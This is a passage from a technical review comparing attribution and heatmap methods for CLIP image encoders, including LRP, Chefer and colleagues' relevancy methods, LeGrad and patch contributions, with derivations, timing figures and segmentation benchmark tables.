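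Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to an output with a relevance of 1, they receive 3/4 and 1/4. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Unlike rollout, LRP passes relevance through the MLPs and value vectors as well as the attention weights.

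The rule assumes that activations are never negative, which doesn't hold in a transformer, so Chefer and colleagues keep only the products $x_jw_{ji}$ that are zero or positive. They also treat two other operations separately. A residual connection adds two vectors. If their entries are 100 and −99, the output is 1, and dividing the relevance proportionally gives 100 and −99. These sum to 1 but can hide everything else in the map. Attention multiplies weights by values, and each factor would receive the full relevance, which would double the total.

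Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches so that each receives a non-negative share and the shares add up to the original total. In the residual example, the branches get 100/199 and 99/199, or about half each. This keeps the numbers stable, but the branch that contributed −99 now has positive relevance. The rescaling is a design choice that the network's computation doesn't determine.

Plain LRP also depends very little on the chosen class. When Chefer and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier, its maps for the predicted class and the true class had perturbation scores within 0.01 percentage points of each other.

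Partial LRP computes relevance only back to the last attention layer and uses it to weight the heads there, whereas raw attention assumes that all heads count equally. Chefer and colleagues credit the method to Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* gives good reason to doubt that assumption. They removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

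### Gradient-weighted relevancy

The method that Chefer and colleagues proposed in 2020 combines relevance, gradients and rollout. For each layer they compute

$$\bar A^{l}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A^{l,h}\odot R^{l,h}\right)^{+}$$

and multiply these matrices across layers as rollout does. $\nabla A^{l,h}$ is the gradient of the score with respect to a head's attention matrix, $R^{l,h}$ is the relevance that LRP assigns to that matrix, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gradient makes the map specific to a class or text. Setting negative products to zero removes connections that count against it.

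This is the most complete attempt to follow the whole computation. Chefer and colleagues measured how much the earlier layers add, using an ordinary classifier on ImageNet-Segmentation. The full method had an mIoU of 61.95%, compared with 59.93% using only the last layer and 39.06% using only a layer near the input. Tracing importance through the earlier layers improved localization by about two points, much less than the argument that evidence builds up over many layers might suggest. A segmentation score can't show whether the earlier layers made the map more faithful.

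Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then replaced the relevance with the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A^{l}=\frac1H\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A^{l,h}\odot A^{l,h}\right)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{l}R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix and is updated at each layer, from first to last. Since $R+\bar A^{l}R=(I+\bar A^{l})R$, the final $R$ is again a product of the matrices $I+\bar A^{l}$. Much of the 2021 paper deals with models in which image and text tokens attend to each other, but CLIP's image encoder has only self-attention, so these two formulas are enough.

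The simpler version needs a few hooks, which are pieces of code that record a layer's values as it runs, while LRP needs a custom implementation of every layer. The simpler method performed about as well as the older one on an ImageNet classifier. When the least important pixels were removed first, where higher is better, the classifier's accuracy averaged 54.61% with the simpler method and 54.16% with the older one. When the most important pixels were removed first, where lower is better, the figures were 17.32% and 17.03%. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary.

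Because the method multiplies across layers, rescaling the score can change the pattern of the map. With two layers, the product contains the terms $\bar A^{1}+\bar A^{2}+\bar A^{2}\bar A^{1}$. Multiplying the score by a constant $k$ multiplies the first two terms by $k$ and the last by $k^{2}$. CLIP multiplies its similarities by a learned constant during training, so a map computed from the multiplied score can differ from one computed from the similarity. When the entries are small, the last term contributes little and the method is close to adding up the layers.

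### LeGrad

Bousselham and colleagues' LeGrad drops the attention weight and uses the gradient alone. It also computes a separate score at every layer, while the other gradient methods use only the model's final score.

The score at layer $l$ comes from the average of all the tokens after that layer, including the class token:

$$\bar z^{l}=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}z_i^{l}$$

LeGrad compares this average with the text embedding, as if the encoder had ended there, and the inner product is the layer's score $s^{l}$. It then takes the gradient of $s^{l}$ with respect to the attention matrices of the same layer, sets the negative entries to zero, and averages over the heads and over the tokens that pay attention:

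$$E_j^{l}=\frac{1}{H(N+1)}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial s^{l}}{\partial A_{ij}^{l,h}}\right)^{+}$$

This leaves one number for each token $j$ that receives attention. LeGrad discards the class token's number, averages the remaining map over all layers, enlarges it to the size of the image and rescales it to the range 0 to 1. A patch is bright if increasing the attention to it would bring the tokens closer to the text, regardless of how much attention it receives now.

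The gradient of $s^{l}$ passes only through the rest of layer $l$, not through the layers above it. LeGrad therefore doesn't measure how an early layer affects CLIP's final score, and is closer in this respect to the direct sum than to gradient-weighted relevancy. Bousselham and colleagues describe the map as a patch's influence on the prediction "at that stage". Even at the last layer, $s^{l}$ differs from CLIP's own score, because CLIP keeps only the class token, while LeGrad averages it with the patch tokens (196 in ViT-B/16).

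Bousselham and colleagues give two reasons for using the gradient alone. First, raw attention often puts very high weights on a few background patches, and methods that multiply by these weights highlight the same patches. They argue that these bright spots appear for any prompt, so their gradients are small and LeGrad filters them out. Second, activations have different ranges in different layers, which makes them hard to combine, but they find that gradients can be added up without rescaling. When they averaged Grad-CAM over layers in the same way, its results improved only slightly.

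To test the design, they removed its parts one at a time and ran a perturbation test on ViT-L/14, removing the least important regions first, so a higher score is better. Without clipping and with only the last layer's features, the score was 47.81. Clipping alone raised it to 49.32, using features from every layer raised it to 52.01, and the two together raised it to 54.48. Both changes also helped in this test on the larger ViT-H/14. But when they removed the most important regions first, clipping made no difference to the version that used every layer.

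The number of layers to include depends on the model. In the perturbation test, ViT-B/16 did best with only some of its layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 benefited from more. Bousselham and colleagues also compared several ViT-L/14 models trained on different data. In OpenAI's version, the last layer contributed most to the map, while in MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the second-to-last layer did. The middle layers contributed more for the class "person" than for other classes. These differences are a reason to average over layers instead of choosing one in advance.

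LeGrad needs a small change for SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP that forms its image embedding with an attention-pooling layer. In this layer, a learned query attends to the final patch tokens, and the weighted sum of their values becomes the embedding. LeGrad applies the pooling layer to the tokens after every layer $l$, compares each result with the text, and takes the gradient with respect to the pooling layer's attention map instead of the ordinary self-attention maps.

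Bousselham and colleagues found that, on SigLIP, all the methods they tested highlighted the same background regions whatever the text. To correct for this, they computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set the main map to zero wherever the second one exceeded 0.8. This serves a similar purpose to Gandelsman and colleagues' subtraction of the average heatmap, but it doesn't need a list of classes.

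### A derivation that links the methods

In the last layer, several of these methods combine the same two quantities. This follows from their formulas if we hold the layer-normalization scale fixed, ignore the final MLP, and use the inner product $S$ of the image and text embeddings instead of their cosine similarity.

Under these assumptions, the last attention layer adds the following to $S$:

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{L,h}\,\langle P\,W_{VO}^{L,h}z_i^{L-1},\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

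Each attention weight appears in one term, multiplied by a number that depends on the token and the text. That number is therefore the gradient of $S$ with respect to the weight:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\alpha_i^{L,h}}=\langle P\,W_{VO}^{L,h}z_i^{L-1},\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

Multiplying both sides by the weight and adding up the heads gives

$$\sum_h\alpha_i^{L,h}\frac{\partial S}{\partial\alpha_i^{L,h}}=\sum_h\langle c_{i,L,h},\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

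The right-hand side is the contribution of patch $i$ through the last layer. For that layer, the patch-contribution heatmap is therefore attention times gradient, although computing it doesn't require backpropagation. Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method sets negative values of this product to zero in each head, then averages over heads. LeGrad sets negative gradients to zero and leaves out the attention weight. It also averages over tokens, which doesn't change the pattern under these assumptions because patch $j$'s value vector has the same effect on the average whichever token receives it.

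The worked example from the previous section shows how much these choices can matter. Here the score is the "dog" score minus the "grass" score, so the text direction is (1, −1). LeGrad's row leaves out a constant factor.

| Quantity | Muzzle | Back | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention weight | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Head 1: gradient | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Head 2: attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
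| Head 2: gradient | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Raw attention | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Patch contribution | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| LeGrad before rescaling | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lawn lowers the score by 0.6 through head 1 and raises it by 0.4 through head 2, so its net patch contribution is −0.2. Gradient-weighted attention discards the −0.6 and shows the lawn as evidence for a dog. LeGrad makes the lawn as bright as the muzzle, because any extra attention to the lawn in head 2 would raise the score. After rescaling, the muzzle and the lawn would both be 1 and the back would be 0.

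All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The patch contribution measures the net amount a patch added to the score, gradient-weighted attention measures the connections that raised the score, and LeGrad measures where more attention would raise it. They simplify by treating each attention weight as if it could change alone, although a head's weights must sum to one. More attention to a patch with a positive gradient could therefore lower the score by taking attention away from a more useful patch.

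The methods differ more for earlier layers. The patch-contribution heatmap counts only what the class token received directly. The full gradient of $S$ also includes how later attention layers and MLPs process the change, as well as attention between patches, which affects the class token only indirectly. The main methods therefore differ in four choices.

| Method | Attention factor | Clipping | Gradient | Combining layers |
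|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Weight | None | None | Last layer only |
| Attention rollout | Weight | None | None | Product, with identity added |
| Patch contribution | Weight | None | Direct effect on the final score | Sum |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | Propagated relevance | Negative products | Total effect on the final score | Product, with identity added |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | Weight | Negative products | Total effect on the final score | Product, with identity added |
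| LeGrad | None | Negative gradients | Effect on each layer's own score | Average |

Any of these choices could explain why one method scores better than another. LeGrad and the patch-contribution heatmap differ in all of them except how they combine layers, where a sum and an average differ only by a constant factor. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that dropping the attention weight is what helps, because the last layer's value vectors located objects far less well without it. But they didn't clip each head separately or combine layers, so their test doesn't settle whether LeGrad needs the weight.

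### Running cost

Bousselham and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 images with ViT-B/16.

| Method | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 108 |
| AttentionCAM | 103 |
| LeGrad | 96 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 21 |
| LRP | 4.0 |
| Patch contribution | 3.8 |

LeGrad was about 25 times as fast as the patch-contribution heatmap, which is surprising because the heatmap needs no backward pass. Bousselham and colleagues don't report the hardware or describe the code behind the figure of 3.8, but a rough count of the arithmetic suggests that most of the gap isn't inherent to the methods.

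ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and one pass over an image takes roughly 17 billion multiplications. To make a map for one text, a program doesn't have to build the vectors $c_{i,l,h}$ at all. It can move the matrices to the other side of the inner product:

$$\langle P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}W_{VO}^{l,h}z_i^{l-1},\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,\langle z_i^{l-1},\,(W_{VO}^{l,h})^{\top}P^{\top}M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

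The right-hand vector in the last inner product is the same for every patch, so the program computes it once per head. It then computes one inner product for each of the 196 patches in each of the 144 heads. This takes about 22 million multiplications, little more than a thousandth of the computation in the image pass. Layer normalization adds a few corrections that require little computation. A program written this way should run at close to the speed of the encoder and at least as fast as a gradient method.

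A program that builds and stores every vector does far more work. For ViT-B/16, it produces more than 28,000 vectors per image, and multiplying them all by the output matrices takes about 12 billion multiplications. That would still less than double the arithmetic of the image pass, so the rest of the slowdown probably comes from moving data in memory or from other details of the code.

The gap between LeGrad and the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues needs a similar check. Bousselham and colleagues attribute it to the matrix multiplication across layers, but multiplying twelve 197 by 197 matrices takes fewer than 100 million multiplications, under 1% of the computation in an image pass. The backward pass is a more plausible inherent cause, since the 2021 method requires gradients back to the first layer, while each of LeGrad's gradients can stop within its own layer.

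The comparison also depends on the number of texts per image. At the reported speeds, LeGrad takes about 10 milliseconds per map and the patch-contribution heatmap about 263. If nearly all of the 263 milliseconds went into work that doesn't depend on the text, even the slow program would match LeGrad's total time at about 25 texts per image. LeGrad can reuse its forward pass for further texts, which would raise that number.

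## Which map matches the object in single-object images

Gandelsman and colleagues were the first to compare the patch-contribution heatmap with attribution methods on ImageNet-Segmentation, whose photos mostly show one main object. The heatmap scored highest on all three metrics.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contribution | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
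| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Attention rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |

The patch-contribution heatmap led the next best method by 4.9 points in pixel accuracy, 7.0 in mIoU and 3.3 in mAP. Grad-CAM came second in pixel accuracy, and Chefer and colleagues' method came second in the other two.

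Raw attention does not use the text, yet its mAP is only 2.2 points below that of Chefer and colleagues' method, which does. Each photo has one main object, so a method can score well by highlighting whatever stands out. A high score on this dataset therefore shows that a map locates the main object, but not that the map depends on the object's name.

Some of the lead of patch contributions may also come from a correction to their heatmaps. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes. They can't have done the same for raw attention or rollout, because those maps are identical for every class and subtracting the average would leave nothing. They don't say whether they applied the correction to Grad-CAM, LRP or Chefer and colleagues' method, or what their own heatmap scores without it.

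### Four scores for the same heatmap

Three later papers also report scores for the patch-contribution heatmap, and the four sets of results differ widely in mIoU.

| Source | Model | Threshold | Average map subtracted | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023 | Not stated for this test | Value not given | Yes | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024 | ViT-B-32 | Not stated for this heatmap | Not stated | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
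| Kazmierczak and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 76.78 | 57.14 | 82.89 |
| Bousselham and colleagues, 2024 | ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | Not stated | 73.01 | 40.26 | 81.4 |

The mIoU scores span 17.8 points, but pixel accuracy spans only 3.8 and mAP only 2.7. Since mAP doesn't depend on a threshold, the runs seem to rank the pixels about equally well, so the low mIoU in Bousselham and colleagues' run probably comes from the step that turns the map into a mask.

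Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that each study pooled the pixels of all images and averaged the foreground and background IoU. Let $a$ be the pixel accuracy and $t$ the share of all pixels that the map correctly marks as object. Every wrongly labelled pixel belongs to both unions, so

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac12\left(\frac{t}{t+1-a}+\frac{a-t}{1-t}\right)$$

The published accuracy and mIoU then determine $t$, and with it the two separate IoU scores.

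| Run | Implied foreground IoU | Implied background IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Patch contribution, original comparison | 38% | 71% |
| Patch contribution, ViT-B-32 | 45% | 71% |
| Patch contribution, Kazmierczak and colleagues | 42% | 72% |
| Patch contribution, Bousselham and colleagues | 8% | 72% |
| LeGrad, Bousselham and colleagues | 45% | 72% |

The background scores are almost equal, but the foreground score drops to 8% in Bousselham and colleagues' run. Their patch-contribution masks would then have been nearly empty, with only 2.4% of all pixels correctly marked as object. This barely lowers pixel accuracy because most pixels are background. Under the same assumption, a completely empty mask would score at least 70.6%, more than any of the older methods in the original comparison.

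The equation has a second solution, in which the masks cover nearly the whole photo and objects fill more than 70% of the pixels. This is less likely, because a threshold of 0.5 on a map with a few very bright patches marks too few pixels. If the studies averaged IoU image by image, these figures are only approximate.

A single stray patch can produce this pattern. In a grid of 196 patches, for example, 60 object patches might score 0.4, one background patch 1.0 and the rest 0. A threshold of 0.5 marks only the stray patch, so the foreground IoU is 0, although pixel accuracy is 69% and average precision is 94%. A threshold at the map's mean, about 0.13, marks all 60 object patches and the stray one, so the foreground IoU is 98%.

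Subtracting the average heatmap can also fix this. If the stray patch is equally bright for every class, the subtraction removes it and leaves the object patches brightest. CLIP may well produce such patches. Kazmierczak and colleagues filter out effects they attribute to high-norm tokens. These are patch tokens with unusually large activations that hold global rather than local information.

It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the threshold and how much from the subtraction. Bousselham and colleagues give the threshold they used for the patch-contribution heatmap, but no other details of how they ran it. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues also gave a threshold of 0.5, but only for their new neuron-based maps. If they also used it for patch contributions, their mIoU of 58.1 means that this threshold alone doesn't ruin the masks. A missing subtraction would then be a likelier cause,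 as would differences in rescaling or in the model.

The choice of model probably explains part of the smaller differences. ViT-B-32 divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, compared with 196 or more in the models that Gandelsman and colleagues used in 2023. Its map is much coarser but scores 3.6 points higher in mIoU and 2.5 points higher in mAP. Fine detail may matter little when the object is large, but the two models also differ in their training data, so patch size may not be the reason.

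### Baselines that three papers share

Bousselham et al. and Kazmierczak et al. also list scores for the six older methods, but both groups almost certainly copied them from the original comparison. All 18 numbers match it to two decimals in both papers, which would be very unlikely if the groups had rerun the methods. A match would be especially unlikely for Bousselham et al., who used the prompt "A photo of a [class]", while the original comparison gave "An image of a {class}" as its example.

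Bousselham and colleagues' table lists a new score for patch contributions next to scores copied from earlier papers for every other method. This is common practice, but it makes the table hard to interpret. Patch contributions rank below raw attention, rollout and partial LRP in mIoU, but above all three in pixel accuracy and mAP. The low mIoU rank could simply reflect a difference in how the masks were made.

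The papers also disagree about which method produced one set of shared baseline scores. The original comparison attributes the scores 69.21, 47.47 and 78.29 to Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, while Bousselham and colleagues and Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute them to the simpler 2021 method. At least one attribution must be wrong, unless the two methods scored the same to two decimals on every metric. The methods performed about equally in perturbation tests on an ImageNet classifier, so the mix-up may not matter much, but those tests don't show how well either one segments objects with CLIP.

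Kazmierczak and colleagues say they segmented classes "across the entire test set" of ImageNet, but they don't say whether this means the 4,276 images of ImageNet-Segmentation. If they used other images, their score for patch contributions isn't comparable with the baseline scores they copied.

These three papers therefore share one set of baseline measurements. Gandelsman and colleagues' 2024 paper provides a second set, in which every score differs from the 2023 one.

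### How the ranking changes with the model

The 2024 comparison used OpenAI's ViT-B-32, and patch contributions again beat all the older methods.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial LRP | 55.0 | 35.5 | 66.9 |
| Attention rollout | 61.8 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| LRP | 62.9 | 35.8 | 68.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
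| Patch contribution | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |

The lead over the best older method was 6.9 points in pixel accuracy, 8.3 in mIoU and 4.1 in mAP, slightly larger than in 2023. This is the best evidence that the advantage is real, because the lead appears with a second set of baseline scores and on every metric, including mAP, which doesn't need a threshold. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the same group ran both comparisons and may have used the same code.

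The order of the older methods changed more. Raw attention narrowly beat Chefer and colleagues' method on all three metrics. Partial LRP fell to last place in pixel accuracy and mIoU.

The order changes again for a vision transformer trained as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Chefer and colleagues reported an mIoU of 61.95 for their 2020 method on such a model. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) lists the same score but labels the model as CLIP. Its score for patch contributions also matches the one in the original comparison. Its other scores for older methods probably come from the same classifier experiment, in which case the first column below shows results for the classifier rather than for CLIP.

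| Method | mIoU, probably supervised classifier | mIoU, CLIP, 2023 comparison | mIoU, CLIP ViT-B-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 61.95 | 47.47 | 49.1 |
| Partial LRP | 57.94 | 40.71 | 35.5 |
| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 40.64 | 42.6 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 43.83 | 49.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 44.50 | 39.3 |
| LRP | 32.89 | 33.57 | 35.8 |
| Patch contribution | Not reported | 54.50 | 58.1 |

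Rollout, which traces attention through the layers, scores 9 points higher than raw attention on the classifier, but 3 points lower in the first CLIP comparison and 7 points lower in the second. Chefer and colleagues' method is more consistent, ranking first or second among the older methods in every comparison.

The older method's mIoU of 61.95 is higher than any of the four scores for patch contributions, so it appears to do better in Helbling and colleagues' table. But if that score comes from the classifier, the table compares two models as well as two methods. A fair test would compute patch contributions on the classifier too, using the weights for each class in place of the text embedding. None of the papers compared here reports that result.

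### ConceptAttention and single-class PASCAL VOC

Helbling and colleagues' own method, ConceptAttention, explains a different kind of model. It uses Flux, which generates images from text. (Kazmierczak and colleagues confusingly call the patch-contribution heatmap "Concept Attention" as well.)

To segment a photo, Helbling and colleagues encode it, add noise, and pass it through Flux with a list of short concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". The concepts receive information from the image and from one another, but the image patches receive none from the concepts, so adding a concept doesn't change how Flux processes the photo. In each attention layer, the method takes the inner product of every patch's output vector with every concept's output vector. It then applies a softmax across the concepts at each patch, so a higher score for one concept lowers the others, and averages the maps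 over the last 10 of the 18 layers that process image and text in separate streams.

On ImageNet-Segmentation, ConceptAttention scored 83.07 in pixel accuracy, 71.04 in mIoU and 90.45 in mAP, well above every result for CLIP. The setup helped somewhat, because Helbling and colleagues shortened class names such as "Maltese dog" to "dog" and supplied a fixed list of background concepts to compete with the object. Without the softmax, the scores fell to 78.75, 64.95 and 88.39. These are still higher than the best scores for patch contributions, but they don't explain why CLIP matched an image with a text.

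DINO is a vision transformer that uses no text, even in training, and its attention maps scored 81.97, 69.44 and 86.12. Another model may therefore be a better choice for outlining the object, but a map from DINO or Flux can't explain CLIP's score.

The mIoU gaps in Helbling and colleagues' ImageNet-Segmentation results are also misleading. For DINO and all the diffusion-model methods, the published mIoU follows from the pixel accuracy $a$ to within about 0.01 points:

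$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{a}{2-a}$$

This formula results from adding up the foreground and background intersections and dividing by the sum of their unions, instead of computing an IoU for each and averaging the two. An mIoU calculated this way contains no information beyond pixel accuracy. The scores labelled as CLIP don't follow the formula, which is further evidence that Helbling and colleagues took them from elsewhere.

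Applying the formula to every method would raise the score for patch contributions from 54.50 to 60.3 and the score for Chefer and colleagues' method from 61.95 to 66.3. ConceptAttention's lead would shrink from 16.5 to 10.8 points over patch contributions and from 9.1 to 4.8 points over Chefer and colleagues' method.

Helbling and colleagues also tested the methods on 930 single-class images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photos with annotated objects. They set the threshold at each map's mean.

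| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 48.77 | 31.44 | 52.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.44 | 44.90 | 76.80 |
| Raw attention | 68.51 | 44.81 | 83.63 |
| Attention rollout | 69.81 | 51.26 | 85.34 |
| Partial LRP | 71.52 | 51.39 | 84.86 |
| Patch contribution | 75.00 | 56.24 | 84.79 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 76.90 | 57.08 | 86.74 |
| ConceptAttention | 87.85 | 76.45 | 90.19 |

On single-object images, Chefer and colleagues' method beat patch contributions by 1.9 points in pixel accuracy, 0.8 in mIoU and 1.9 in mAP. Rollout and partial LRP also had slightly higher mAP than patch contributions. If all these scores come from CLIP, as labeled, they are evidence against the claim that patch contributions localize single objects better than older methods.

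The labels may be wrong, however. Chefer and colleagues' method has the highest mIoU, followed by partial LRP, rollout, raw attention and Grad-CAM (almost level), and LRP. This order closely resembles the one on the supervised classifier and differs from both CLIP comparisons. Helbling and colleagues may have used the classifier here too, but the dataset itself could also have changed the order. The advantage of patch contributions over older methods is therefore well supported on ImageNet-Segmentation but uncertain on PASCAL VOC.

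### Patch contributions against LeGrad

Bousselham and colleagues report that LeGrad scores 77.52 in pixel accuracy, 58.66 in mIoU and 82.49 in mAP. In their table, it beats patch contributions by 4.5, 18.4 and 1.1 points. The mIoU gap is so large because their score for patch contributions, 40.26, is unusually low. Against the other three published mIoU scores for patch contributions, LeGrad leads by only 4.2, 1.5 and 0.6 points.

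LeGrad's mAP is 0.9 points higher than the original score for patch contributions, but 0.4 points lower than Kazmierczak and colleagues' score and 1.6 points lower than the ViT-B-32 score. The choice of run can therefore change which method scores higher. Because these comparisons mix models and settings, they don't show that patch contributions are better.

Random variation between images is probably not the main problem. If average precision had a standard deviation of 15 points across images, the standard error of the mean over 4,276 images would be about 0.2 points. A difference of 1.1 points would then be too large to dismiss as chance, but it is smaller than the 2.7-point spread in the published mAP scores for patch contributions.

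The threshold of 0.5 may also suit LeGrad better. LeGrad's averaging could spread brightness more evenly over the object, whereas a single patch that receives a lot of attention can dominate a rescaled patch-contribution heatmap. LeGrad could therefore produce better masks at 0.5 even if both methods ranked the pixels equally well. That would help someone who needs a mask and can't tune the threshold, but it wouldn't show that LeGrad locates the object more accurately.

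To determine which map matches the object better, researchers would need to run both methods on the same CLIP model with the same prompts and report mIoU over a range of thresholds. They would also need to test each method with and without subtracting the average heatmap, since LeGrad might benefit from the correction too.

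## Which map finds a named object among several

A photo with one main object barely tests whether a heatmap follows the text. On ImageNet-Segmentation, raw attention came close to the text-based methods, and DINO's attention maps, which use no text, had a higher mIoU than any CLIP heatmap.

In a photo with several objects, the right answer changes with the text. Suppose a photo shows a dog and a ball that don't overlap. A method that ignores the text marks the same region $M$ for both words. The union of $M$ and the dog is at least as large as $M$, so the IoU with the dog can't exceed the share of $M$ that lies on the dog. The same goes for the ball, and the two shares add up to at most one:

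$$\mathrm{IoU}(M,\text{dog})+\mathrm{IoU}(M,\text{ball})\le\frac{|M\cap\text{dog}|+|M\cap\text{ball}|}{|M|}\le 1$$

The method therefore averages at most 50% over the two words and at most $1/k$ over $k$ separate objects, while a method whose map changes with the text can reach 100%.

### LeGrad and patch contributions on OpenImages V7

Bousselham and colleagues compared patch contributions with attention and gradient methods on OpenImages V7, a collection of varied photographs. Its validation set has 36,702 images and 5,827 labels. The annotations are positive points on the named object and negative points elsewhere. For each class present in an image, they computed a heatmap, thresholded it at 0.5, and compared the resulting mask with the points. The table gives the point-mIoU for three sizes of OpenCLIP.

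| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| AttentionCAM | 5.87 | 4.74 | 1.20 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| Attention rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 |
| Patch contribution | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |

LeGrad scored about five times as high as patch contributions on the smallest model and about twice as high on the other two. No other method reached 10 on any model. If these scores measure how well each map finds the named object, LeGrad is clearly the best of the methods compared.

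Rollout's results give reason to doubt that a map's score depends mainly on how well it follows the text. Rollout ignores the text, yet on ViT-B/16 it scored higher than three methods that use the text and nearly as high as patch contributions.

The scores are also very low. Point-IoU is usually the number of positive points inside the mask, divided by the total of all positive points and the negative points inside the mask. A mask covering a random half of the photo would contain about half of each kind, so it would score about 33% with equal numbers of positive and negative points, and about 17% with only one positive point in five. Most of the methods in the table did worse than this, so their masks were probably far too small.

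Marking the whole photo would score 50% if half the points were positive, slightly more than LeGrad's 48%, and 20% if one in five were. Bousselham and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is hard to say how good LeGrad's score is.

### How much the threshold could explain

On ImageNet-Segmentation, the same threshold apparently left the patch-contribution masks nearly empty. With ViT-B/16, the implied foreground IoU was about 8% for patch contributions and 45% for LeGrad. On OpenImages, patch contributions scored 9.4 and LeGrad scored 48.4.

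These pairs are very similar, although the metrics differ and the ImageNet figures depend on assumptions about averaging. LeGrad's advantage is about the same on photos with one main object as on photos with several. If it came from following the text, it should be larger on photos with several objects. The simplest explanation is that both gaps come mostly from turning maps into masks.

As noted earlier, a fixed threshold may suit LeGrad's more evenly spread maps. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which presents another gradient method for CLIP, reports a similar effect. Its method had higher pixel accuracy and mask IoU without its spatial weights than with them, because maps with more bright pixels inside the object have an advantage on those metrics. LeGrad likewise leaves out the attention weights. Averaging over more layers also improved LeGrad's OpenImages score on all three models, until the score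 levelled off.

Bousselham and colleagues again don't mention subtracting the average heatmap, which might have improved the results for patch contributions. They also don't report searching over thresholds for any method.

The threshold may not explain the whole gap. On ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, patch contributions scored more than twice as high as on ViT-B/16 but still only about half as high as LeGrad. Some of that difference could arise because LeGrad ranks the patches better. No one appears to have published a rerun with subtracted maps, several thresholds or a threshold-free metric, so the experiment supports only the conclusion that LeGrad gives much better masks when the user applies a threshold of 0.5 to a rescaled map.

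Even that result depends on the model. LeGrad's score fell to 25.4 on SigLIP, still well above Grad-CAM's 7.0. Bousselham and colleagues didn't test patch contributions on that model.

### Choosing a label for each patch

One way to avoid the threshold is to compare the scores of several texts for each patch. Helbling and colleagues did this on 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC, giving each patch the concept with the highest score.

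The average-map correction also has no effect on this procedure, because it lowers a patch's score by the same amount for every text. A background patch that is bright for every text is not favored as a result.

Patch contributions reached a pixel accuracy of 73.84% and an mIoU of 38.10. The raw cross-attention maps of the image generator Flux had a higher accuracy, 79.52%, but a lower mIoU, 27.04. ConceptAttention, which also uses Flux, did better than both, at 86.99% and 51.39.

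These results show that patch contributions distinguish between texts to a useful degree, but the comparison included no gradient method for CLIP. The test is also easier than it may seem. It used 1,449 images, the same number as the full PASCAL VOC validation set, so it probably included the 930 photos that show a single class.

### The COCO probe

Liu and colleagues examined the same question inside CLIP, using everyday scenes from COCO. They ran the pointing test described earlier, which checks whether the highest-scoring patch for an object's name falls inside that object's box, and two other tests on the same features.

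Region accuracy is the share of boxes for which the average feature of all patches inside the box is closest to the right category name. The inside–outside gap is the average response to the object's name inside the box minus the average response outside it. The first two numbers in each cell below are percentages.

| Feature | ViT-B/16: region / pointing / gap | ViT-L/14: region / pointing / gap |
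|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3 / 19.9 / −0.042 | 8.7 / 14.0 / −0.048 |
| Values, last layer | 8.4 / 21.8 / 0.000 | 7.4 / 26.4 / 0.005 |
| Contributions, fourth from last | 7.9 / 38.4 / 0.021 | 35.8 / 60.8 / 0.188 |
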